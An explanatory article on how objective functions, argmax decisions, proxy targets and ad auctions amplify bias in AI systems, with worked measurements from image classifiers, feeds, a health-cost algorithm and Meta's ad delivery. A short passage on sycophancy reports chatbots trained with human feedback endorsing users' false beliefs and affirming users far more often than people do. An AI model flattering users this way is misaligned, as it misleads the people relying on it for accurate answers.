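# How objective functions and feedback signals amplify bias in AI systems, and how to counteract it

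## What does it mean for an objective to amplify a bias?

Bias amplification occurs when an AI system shows a bias more strongly than the data or people it learned from. If two thirds of the cooks in a collection of photographs are women, a program that learns from the collection may label more than four fifths of cooks as women. Researchers have reported this effect in image recognition, social media feeds and chatbots. They often look for the cause in the number that training raises or lowers: accuracy for an image classifier, clicks for a feed, or human ratings for a chatbot.

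*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) calls "bias" an overloaded term, since statisticians also use it for any method that gives a skewed picture, such as an opinion survey that reaches people only at work and so misses the unemployed. The sense that matters for amplification is narrower. A system is biased in this sense if its outputs tilt systematically towards a group, a view or a style, and its stated purpose does not justify the tilt. A film service that shows mostly thrillers to someone who asked for them is not biased, even though its outputs tilt towards thrillers.

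### Training, objectives and rewards

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers collect example data and choose an objective function, the quantity that training raises or lowers. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters a little at a time in whichever direction improves that quantity. When the objective measures error, so lower is better, engineers call it a loss.

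A classifier that sorts photographs by activity receives a picture that a person has labelled "cooking" and assigns a probability to each possible activity. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right label, which is about 1.20 if that probability is 0.3 and about 0.11 if it is 0.9. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, makes the changes that lower it, and repeats the process with the next batch of pictures. After thousands of rounds, the model's guesses mostly match the labels. This loss has no term for the balance between women and men, so training gives that balance no weight unless someone adds such a term.

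A social media feed works in much the same way, with users' behaviour in place of labels. Its model predicts engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, and the posts with the highest predicted engagement go to the top. In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets based on predictions of ten such actions, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

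Training a chatbot adds a stage that uses reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes a language model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then has it answer prompts and rates the answers with reward signals. A reward signal is a score for an output, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Often the score comes from a reward model, a second model trained on preference data, which records which of two answers a human rater judged better. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the base model is the language model before training with rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things it tries to reward, and adds that the weighting of the signals shapes the model's behavior.

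### Copying, reducing and amplifying

Suppose women are 66% of the people cooking in a training set, and new pictures have the same mix. A model that labels the cook as a woman in 66% of the new cooking pictures has reproduced the imbalance. At 55% it has reduced the imbalance, and at 84% it has amplified it.

Given the same data, one system can amplify a pattern while another reduces it. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares how often different recommenders suggested films with content warnings, such as for blood or gore, with how often those films appeared in each user's history. A method that recommended the most popular films amplified the flagged content most. Another method, which inferred personal tastes from patterns across all users, recommended less flagged content than the users' histories contained.

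YouTube's recommender is a second case of reduction. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared real users with bots that first watched the same videos as a user and then followed the site's recommendations. On average, the bots ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the users chose, and the difference was larger for heavy consumers of partisan material. A viewing history full of partisan videos is therefore poor evidence by itself that a recommender amplified bias.

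### Two ways to measure it

The standard starting point is Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They worked with imSitu, a collection of images in which annotators had recorded an activity and who or what filled each role in it, such as the agent who does the cooking. For an output o (an activity or object) and a group g, their bias score is that group's share of the cases:

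b(o,g) = c(o,g) / Σ c(o,g′)

Here c(o,g) is the number of times o and g occur together, and the sum runs over all groups g′. With two groups, a score above 0.5 marks a tilt towards g. To measure amplification they computed the score once on the training labels, b\*, and once on the model's predictions for unseen images, b̃, and averaged the difference over the outputs:

mean amplification = (1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o,g) − b\*(o,g)]

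The sum includes only pairs that were already skewed in training, with b\*(o,g) above 1/|G|. Here |G| is the number of groups and |O| is the number of outputs.

In the cooking images, women filled 66% of the agent roles and men 33%, after rounding. In the predictions, women filled 84% and men 16%. The bias score rose by 0.18, while the gap between women and men grew from 33 percentage points to 68. Both figures describe the same change, because each percentage point that shifts from men to women widens the gap by two.

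Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 verbs, the mean amplification was 0.050, or five percentage points. The model amplified the bias for only 45.75% of the verbs and copied or reduced it for the rest. On MS-COCO, another image collection, the mean across 66 kinds of object was 0.036, and about two thirds of the objects showed amplification. Amplification was larger where the training data were already more skewed, averaging 0.072 for verbs with a training score above 0.7 in either direction. For example, men were 88% of the people tuning something in the training images and 100% in the predictions.

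Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the released MS-COCO predictions and found that this older measure could get the direction of bias wrong. One reason is that it ignores base rates. Men are 71% of the people in MS-COCO but appear in only 56% of the images with an oven, so ovens are associated with women. The older measure counts that 56% as a tilt towards men. When the trained model strengthened the association between ovens and women, the measure therefore recorded a *reduction* in bias of 0.10.

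It also combines two different errors. For keyboards, men's share rose from 0.70 in the data to 0.83 in the predictions. That could mean that the presence of a man made the model more likely to predict a keyboard, or that the presence of a keyboard made it more likely to predict a man. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two and found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, and men too often in pictures with keyboards. The amplification came from the gender predictor, so work on the object detector would not have fixed it.

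Their replacement therefore comes in two versions. With A for the group (the protected attribute) and T for the task:

A→T: Δ = P(predicted task | group) − P(task | group)

T→A: Δ = P(predicted group | task) − P(group | task)

If a group and a task occur together more often than they would by chance, meaning P(group and task) > P(group) × P(task), Δ keeps its sign. If they occur together less often, the sign flips, so making a rare pairing even rarer also counts as amplification. The measure is the average of these values over all pairs.

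One of their examples has 40 women, 30 of whom are painting (75%), and 40 men, 10 of whom are painting (25%). If a model predicts painting for 36 of the women (90%) and 4 of the men (10%), Δ is +0.15 for women and −0.15 for men. The directional measure reverses the sign for men and averages the two values, so the A→T amplification is 0.15. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners' work, uses a simpler measure that subtracts the gap between groups in the data from the gap in the predictions. In the painting example, this gives 80 points minus 50, or 0.30, because it adds the two groups' shifts instead of averaging them.

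Wang and Russakovsky showed why the split matters by masking the people in images and comparing models trained on the masked images with models trained on the originals. The older measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, so by that measure, masking made amplification worse. In the directional version, A→T fell slightly below zero because the model had fewer gender cues to influence its object predictions, while T→A rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model now had to predict gender from the objects. A designer who doesn't need to predict gender can remove the second problem by not predicting it. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) applies the same split to image captions.

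These numbers are sensitive to the cut-off a model uses for its predictions. On the MS-COCO test images, the older measure gave 0.040, and the model predicted men in 75.6% of pictures when the true rate was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off for predicting "man" until the two rates matched, the measure fell to 0.001. Most of the apparent amplification in that test therefore came from predicting men too often overall, and little of it was specific to particular objects. Scores also vary between training runs that reach the same accuracy, so a score from one run without error bars is weak evidence.

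### Amplified compared with what?

Every figure so far depends on a baseline, and changing the baseline can turn a measured amplification into a reduction. Wang and Russakovsky asked FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to supply pronouns for occupations and occupations for pronouns. They then compared the same pronoun choices with three baselines. Amplification was 0.137 relative to an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to the counts in English Wikipedia, which is part of the model's training text, and −0.125, a reduction, relative to US labour statistics.

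For a classifier, the training data are the obvious baseline because the objective trains the model to match them. But the training examples used for comparison must resemble the inputs the model is tested on. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) had the image generator Stable Diffusion draw people in 62 occupations and compared the results with its training images. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images. The prompts did not mention gender, but many training captions did, especially when the person's gender was unusual for the job. For example, captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male mechanics. Among engineers in the training images whose captions omitted gender, women were 10%, the same share as in the generated images. Across all occupations,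 the apparent amplification fell from 12.57 to 4.35 percentage points when Seshadri and colleagues used only training captions that resembled the prompts and had no gender words, so the mismatch between captions and prompts accounted for about two thirds of the effect.

A perfectly accurate model has zero amplification by definition, but it can still be unfair, because its data may record unfair treatment. Wang and Russakovsky tested COMPAS, a score used in American criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and found amplification close to zero at almost every cut-off for "high risk". Yet at all realistic cut-offs, the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders marked high risk, was very different for the two racial groups they compared. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that a simple model trained on COMPAS data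 widened the racial disparity. The ratio between the groups' outcome rates, which is 1 at parity, went from 0.48 in the data to 0.37 in the predictions. The article infers that COMPAS itself probably widens the disparity at least as much. Wang and Russakovsky's near-zero result for the actual scores is evidence against that inference, although they measured a difference rather than a ratio.

Amplification is harder to measure in feeds, since no label exists for what a person ought to see. One could compare a topic's share of people's feeds with its share of all posts, but *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that spammers who flood a platform with one kind of post can lower the measured amplification of that kind of post while more people see it. Twitter could make a better comparison because it kept a random 1% of users on its original reverse-chronological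 feed when it introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared how many users in each group encountered a given set of tweets. An amplification ratio of 0% means equal reach, 50% means that users with the ranked feed were 50% more likely to encounter one of the tweets, and 100% means double the reach. Users in the control group still saw what users of the ranked feed chose to share, so Huszár and colleagues expect their figures to be too low.

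A chronological feed reflects whom a user follows, but not which of those accounts' posts the user would choose. Someone may follow a politician and want only the angriest tweets. Milli and colleagues therefore added a second baseline based on what people say they want, known as stated preferences. They showed 806 users tweets from their ranked and chronological feeds, asked whether they wanted to see more like each one, and built a third timeline from the tweets each user valued most. If the ranked feed is angrier than both alternatives, it is hard to argue that it merely gives people what they would choose.

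YouTube, Netflix and Spotify have no natural chronological version to compare against, and the substitute baselines have flaws. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared left- and right-leaning test accounts on X with politically balanced ones, so it could not detect a tilt common to all the accounts. A user's own history can also be a misleading baseline. In the study of content warnings, the recommender that amplified flagged content most on a second dataset, of fan fiction, picked at random, so no objective could have caused the amplification. It presumably occurred because readers' histories held less flagged content than the catalogue did.

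For chatbots, the base model is the cleanest baseline. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study agreement with users at the expense of accuracy. They measure how often a model endorses a false belief signalled in the user's prompt, and count any rise from the base model to the trained one as amplification. If the rate rose from 30% to 45%, for example, training on the reward would have added 15 percentage points. In their analysis, optimising a reward can amplify a bias towards agreement but cannot create one, so its source has to be sought in the reward model and the raters. The raters' preferences therefore provide a second baseline. If raters chose the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons and the trained chatbot endorsed nearly every false claim, training would have greatly amplified their slight preference for agreement.

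A third possibility is to compare models' answers with ordinary human answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a chart from the study, reproduced by The Decoder, the human rate is 39% and the models' rates are 38 to 55 points higher, so the 49 seems to be a gap in percentage points. The difference is large, but a comparison with people cannot show which stage of training produced it.

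## Why does a model trained for accuracy exaggerate patterns in its data?

Suppose 70% of the people cooking in a set of pictures are women, and a program must guess each cook's gender from pictures too blurred to give any clues. If it guesses "woman" every time, it is right 70% of the time. If it guesses "woman" for a random 70% of the pictures and "man" for the rest, it is right only 58% of the time: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 from the women and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 from the men. The more accurate strategy turns a 70/30 split in the pictures into a 100/0 split in the guesses. If the more common gender makes up a share p of the cooks, always guessing it is more accurate than guessing in proportion by (1 − p)(2p − 1), or 12 percentage points here.

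### Correct probabilities, exaggerated answers

The usual training loss pushes a model towards the true share, not an exaggerated one. If 70% of the blurred pictures show women and the model assigns probability q to "woman" for every picture, its expected loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61, compared with 0.76 at q = 0.9. The exaggeration enters afterwards, when someone turns the probability into a single answer by taking the most likely one (argmax).

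*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein et al., 2024) separates the error caused by inaccurate probabilities from the error caused by argmax, which labels each voter with the most probable race. American political campaigns use voter files in which a vendor has guessed each voter's race. Many voters in North Carolina state their race when they register, so the study could check 6.4 million of these guesses. The vendor's labels contained 28.2% fewer African-American voters than the registrations did. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of that shortfall and argmax for 11.9. Relative to the vendor's probabilities, argmax undercounted voters of colour in 48 of 50 states. In Hawaii, where Asian voters are the largest group, it overcounted them.

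Labelling only the voters for whom the model gave one race at least 80% probability made the undercount worse. Drawing each voter's label at random from the model's probabilities matched the overall proportions but mislabelled more individual voters. Dong and colleagues also prove that always choosing the most probable label (argmax) distorts the proportions even when the probabilities are correct, unless the model can identify every case without error.

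How much a model trained for accuracy exaggerates a pattern depends on how informative its inputs are. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) analyses the best possible classifier for two kinds of case whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. Suppose 70% of cases are of one kind and the classifier uses a single measurement. If the centres of the two curves are half a standard deviation apart, the best classifier labels 96% of cases as the more common kind. That share falls to 83% at one standard deviation, 73% at two and 71% at three, close to the true share of 70%. The paper calls the amplification "unavoidable" when the inputs are less informative than the base rate, because any change that removed it would also make the classifier less accurate.

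A system that can work with probabilities, such as one that estimates how many voters belong to each group, does not need argmax. Some classifiers also avoid this exaggeration without any special step. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) cites earlier work in which models that took the top answer still behaved, under certain conditions, as if they were sampling from their probabilities.

### Group membership as a shortcut

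Choosing the highest-scoring label (argmax) exaggerates whatever evidence the model uses. If a person's gender is easy to see in a photograph but their activity is not, a model can lower its loss by using gender to guess the activity. It will then label some women as cooking when they are doing something else.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested this with artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They took standard datasets of small images and randomly assigned each kind of object to a positive or a negative class. They then created two groups by inverting some of the images, as in a photographic negative, and leaving the rest normal. They inverted positive images at a rate of 1/2 − ε and negative images at 1/2 + ε, so ε set the strength of the bias. At ε = 0.3, for example, 20% of positive and 80% of negative images were inverted. A model that classified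 images only by whether they were inverted would be right 80% of the time, and would turn the 80/20 split in the data into 100/0 in its predictions.

The trained networks consistently amplified the bias at intermediate values of ε, though not to that extent. They did not amplify it when the groups were unrelated to the classes. On the simpler images, they also did not amplify it when group determined class completely, because the bias was already at its maximum.

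Amplification changed a great deal during training. With ε = 0.3, the network soon became accurate on images whose class was typical of their group, but its accuracy on the others was very low. As it began to use the objects themselves, its accuracy on the other images improved and amplification declined, then rose slightly near the end. Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the network had to predict the inversion and the object defined the group. This time the network reduced the bias early in training.

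They also blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The networks reduced the bias when the group picture was faint, and amplified it only when the group picture was more visible than the class picture. This is the best evidence for the shortcut explanation, because only the visibility changed, not the strength of the bias in the data.

Amplification was also lowest in networks of intermediate capacity and rose on either side, whether Hall and colleagues varied the network's depth, its width or its weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. They suggest that a small network can extract only the easy cue, while a large one extracts both cues and uses the group to make its predictions more confident. A weight decay of 0.00019 gave the best accuracy, but 0.00052 gave the least amplification, so tuning for accuracy alone would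 have missed the least biased setting.

Amplification fell once the training set grew past a certain size. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, probably because the networks never learned the pattern. Overconfidence, where a model is right less often than its predicted probabilities imply, was a weak explanation. Overconfidence and amplification rose together among larger networks, but among the smallest ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

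All these experiments used images, with two classes and two groups. In most of them, the group was also very easy to recognise. A network trained to detect inversion was right 96% to 100% of the time. Whether real groups are easier to recognise than the classes has to be tested in each case. A developer who wants to test this may have to build a model that predicts race or gender, which many would rather avoid.

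### The minority's small share of the average loss

A small group has a further disadvantage, which comes from averaging the loss over all examples. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the total loss into a majority part and a minority part:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ<sub>majority</sub> ℓ + (1/n) Σ<sub>minority</sub> ℓ = L1(θ) + L0(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss on one example, and n is the total number of examples. Both sums are divided by n, so a group's weight is its share of the data. If the minority makes up 3% of the data, reducing the majority's average loss by a given amount lowers L about 32 times as much as the same reduction for the minority.

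Bachoc and colleagues call a predictor "stereotypical" if it is a solution for the majority loss L1 alone. They prove that when the minority loss L0 is small enough, each solution for the full loss L lies within 4τ/δ of a stereotypical one. Here τ bounds the slope and curvature of the minority loss, and δ measures how sharply the majority loss curves near its solutions. Outside small regions around the stereotypical solutions, any small step down the slope of L also lowers L1, so most of the training path improves predictions for the majority. Predictions for the minority can improve while those for the majority worsen only in the last stretch, which is short but slow because the slope of L is tiny near a stereotypical solution.

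Their one-parameter example shows the delay. Let the majority's loss be L1 = x²/2 and the minority's be L0 = 0.01(x − 1)²/2, which are lowest at x = 0 and x = 1. The total loss is lowest at about x = 0.0099. Starting from x = −2 with a step size of 0.01, training takes about 525 steps to reach 0 and about 230 more to cover 90% of the remaining distance. Even the fully trained model fits the minority poorly, because both groups share one parameter. Longer training can fix the problem only if the model is flexible enough to fit both groups.

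Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, on a two-class task in which the minority made up about 3% of the data. They trained it first on the majority alone, then on all the data. The second stage took an average of 469 epochs (passes through the data) to reach the corresponding full-data solution, although the parameters changed by only about 0.6% overall.

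That starting point was deliberately bad. In a related test from a random start, the network reached 99% accuracy overall after 100 epochs. It reached 99% on the minority after 140 epochs, compared with 600 from the bad start. The 469 epochs are better read as the time needed to escape a stereotypical solution than as the usual delay.

In another test they used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images of each of ten kinds of object, and removed most of the images of one kind. They recorded when the network reached 90% accuracy overall and how much longer it took to reach 90% on the rare kind. The table gives this extra training time as a percentage of the time taken to reach 90% overall.

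| Network | Parameters | 50 rare images | 500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 543,000 | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

With 50 rare images, ResNet-18's accuracy on them stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. Stopping training during that time would leave a model that almost never recognised the rare kind, even if its overall accuracy looked good. The delay disappeared when the imbalance was mild, and larger networks caught up faster.

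The delay depends on more than the minority's size. High-income women made up 3% of a set of census records, and a network needed 416% more training to reach 90% accuracy on them. Bluish pictures made up about 3% of a set of satellite images, but a network needed only 45% more training to reach that accuracy on them.

### Regularisation, training time and model size

Those delays refer to accuracy on the training examples, which a large network can memorise without doing well on new ones. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses errors on new data instead. Its theory covers ridge regression, which fits a linear formula by minimising squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights, a form of regularisation. To study model size, the paper uses a simplified stand-in for a neural network, in which the inputs first pass through a layer of random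 weights whose width can be varied.

They also define amplification differently from the measures in the previous section. They compare one joint model, f, with separate models, f₁ and f₂, each trained on one group:

amplification = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)| / |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|

R₁ and R₂ are the expected errors on new cases from each group. If the joint model's errors are 0.30 and 0.10 and the separate models' errors are 0.25 and 0.15, the gap is 0.20 with joint training and 0.10 with separate training, so the ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means joint training narrowed the gap.

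In one set of calculations, with three input features for every four training examples, a strong regularisation penalty kept the ratio close to 1. As the penalty weakened, the ratio generally rose above 1 and levelled off in models with more parameters than training examples, and generally fell below 1 in models with fewer. When the numbers of parameters and examples were close, the ratio first fell and then rose, so an intermediate penalty worked best. Subramonian and colleagues treat a weaker penalty as roughly equivalent to longer training (λ = 1/t, where t is training time) and conclude that there may also be a best time to stop training.

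The two groups were the same size in these calculations, so a joint model can widen a gap even when neither group is a minority. It can also narrow a gap, as Subramonian and colleagues found in an experiment with red and green handwritten digits. They gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A network trained on green digits alone did much worse than one trained on red digits alone. A single network trained on both had a much smaller gap between the two colors, because what it learned from the cleaner red labels also applied to the green digits.

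Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training to help minorities, whereas in this theory both can widen the gap. The two results are compatible because the first concerns how soon a network fits the minority's training examples, and the second concerns how well it predicts new cases. Bachoc and colleagues also warn that very large networks may pick up spurious correlations. No rule about network size or training time holds across these studies, so the safest guide for a developer is probably the error on minority examples held back from training.

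### Evidence from large models

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a commentary, states that studies typically find that language models exaggerate the biases in their training data. Few studies can test this directly, because most developers do not release their data.

Argmax, which always picks the most likely option, is an unlikely cause of the exaggeration in OLMo 7B, an open language model. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared how often 220 occupations appeared with male and female words in the model's training text and in its output. The average distance from an even split was 0.25 in the training text and 0.35 in the base model's output, which is like going from 75/25 to 85/15. The model drew its words at random under four different settings, and the choice of setting made almost no difference. Part of the increase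 may come from the measurement, however, because Thaler and colleagues counted words in sentences for the training text but classified whole passages for the output, and discarded any passage that mentioned both genders. In two versions of the model with further training on instructions, the direction changed, and one of them over-represented women in most occupations.

Language models also differ from Hall and colleagues' image classifiers in when the bias appears. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved stages of language models and recorded how often each preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The preference was stronger for word pairs that occurred together more often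 in the training text. It then stayed roughly level, without the decline that Hall and colleagues saw as their classifiers learned to use better cues. One possible reason is that word associations are part of what a language model has to predict, so further training does less to remove them. The study measured bias rather than amplification, so it cannot show whether the preference was stronger than the text warranted.

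Larger and newer models have not reliably solved the problem. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger biases about politicians, countries and companies in larger models than in smaller ones. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 77%, 77%, 81% and 70% of the pictures, from the oldest version to the newest. Women are 48% of American scientists but were 1% to 18% of the generated ones. Comparisons with the labour market do not show how much of the imbalance was already in the training images.

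Some biases in large models don't look like exaggerations of the data. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 7B write stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. The model made the workers women more often than in US employment figures, except in the most male-dominated occupations. Each stage of training after the base model strengthened this tendency, and by the last stage the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those of the base model. The base model needed a differently worded prompt, which could account for some of the first increase, but the odds kept rising between later stages that used the same prompt. In the examples used for the first of these stages, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations in the study referred to men. If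 the model had exaggerated that occupational pattern, its stories would have contained more men.

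## What happens when the measured target stands in for the real goal?

A photograph labelled "cooking" usually shows someone cooking, so a classifier that matched its labels perfectly would do what its designers want. Many other systems learn from a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. A hospital has no record of how much care each patient needs, so a system's designers may use what each patient cost as a proxy. A feed's designers may use clicks as a proxy for interest, and a chatbot's designers may use raters' approval for quality. A model can predict its proxy perfectly and still be biased if the proxy differs from the goal by different amounts for different groups.

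Let H be the care a patient needs, in dollars, and Y the amount the hospital actually spends. For a patient in group g:

Y = H + b(g) + ε

Here b(g) is the average error for the group, and ε is chance variation that averages zero. No predictor can foresee the chance part, so the best possible score is S = H + b(g). If patients from groups 1 and 2 have the same score, their needs differ by:

H₁ − H₂ = b(2) − b(1)

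Suppose b is zero for group 1 and −$2,000 for group 2. A patient in group 2 who needs $12,000 of care then gets the same score as a patient in group 1 who needs $10,000. The loss is already as low as it can go, so more training or more data of the same kind will not close the gap. If b were the same for both groups, it would cancel out and the ranking would be correct.

A cut-off can enlarge the effect of a proxy error. Suppose two groups are equally ill and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the proxy error lowers group 2's average score by 0.3 standard deviations. A cut-off that selects 3% of group 1 will select only about 1.5% of group 2.

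Leaving a patient's group out of the inputs helps only if no other input contains the error. If the inputs revealed only the patient's need, equally ill patients would get equal scores. But past spending usually contains the same error as future spending, so a model that uses it can reproduce much of b(g) without any record of the group.

### Cost in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their medical costs for the next year. Patients above the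 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, which outside researchers rarely see. They also had the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm looked fair when judged by its own target, the cost of care. At the median score, for example, care for Black patients later cost $5,147 and care for White patients cost $4,995.

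But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The gap came from spending, because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and the demands of work, and to patients' relationships with doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

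They then trained three new models the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the top 3% of patients by each model's score. It gives the share of all patients' costs and chronic conditions this group accounted for, and the share of the group who were Black. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
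|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The larger change in the paper's summary, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. In the simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

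Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have raised their share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, used with the same inputs and training process, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

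### Bids, predicted clicks and prices

An employer who advertises a job wants suitable people to see it, but the platform's delivery system is often designed to get the most clicks for the budget. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender neutral, and found that fewer women than men saw it. They attribute this to price. Many advertisers compete for younger women, so showing them an ad costs more, and an algorithm that minimizes cost shows it to men instead. Lack of interest is a poor explanation, because women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it.

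Whenever Meta can show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user, and the one with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will click or take whatever other action the advertiser wants. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click and the quality score is zero. If the predicted click rate is 5% for women and 4% for men, the job ad is worth 5 cents in an auction for a woman and 4 cents in an auction for a man. If the best competing ad is worth 6 cents for women and 3 cents for men, only men see the job ad, even though women are more likely to click.

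Differences in predicted click rates can have the same effect even when prices are equal. Suppose the best competing ad is worth 3.5 cents for everyone, and the predicted click rate is 3% for women and 4% for men. Again, only men see the job ad. The auction turns a difference of one percentage point into an all-or-nothing outcome, as a classifier does when it always picks the most probable label. In practice, competing bids vary, so the skew is usually partial. Prices and predictions can both produce this skew without anyone intending to discriminate.

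In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested the two causes separately on Facebook. To test price, they ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% men at very low budgets and less than 45% men at high budgets. This fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation, since an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for expensive users.

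To test the effect of prediction, the researchers kept the budget, timing and audience settings the same and changed the ad's content. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. The ads all faced the same competition from other advertisers, so price cannot explain the differences between their audiences.

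The skew appeared as soon as the ads started running, before many users could respond. Ali and colleagues suspected that Facebook was classifying the pictures automatically, so they made some 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but software could still read the image. Among all US users, the audience was about 60% men for ads with hidden images of stereotypically male interests and about 45% men for stereotypically female ones. This is strong evidence that the platform's own predictions caused much of the skew.

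Some skew may mean that the system is working. An ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while the audience for a hip-hop ad was 13% white, and Ali and colleagues accept that this could reflect real differences in taste. Skew in job ads is harder to defend on those grounds. A lower average click rate among women is a poor reason not to show a job to the women who would want it. The experiments covered only a small set of ads, so they cannot show how large the skew is for job ads in general.

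### The settlement with Meta and the European rulings

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over discrimination in the delivery of housing ads and announced a settlement the same day. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a system it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The Justice Department later announced that court oversight would run until June 27, 2026.

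VRS compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Meta calculates an ad's variance by adding up the differences between each group's delivered share and its eligible share, then halving the total. The delivered share is the group's share of the times Meta showed the ad. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ads Meta showed to the target audience in the previous 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 40% of the ad's showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%, which means that a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men. The system adjusts the advertiser's bids to reduce the variance. Among housing ads that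 Meta shows at least 1,000 times, 91.7% must have a variance of no more than 10% for gender, and 81% must meet the same limit for race.

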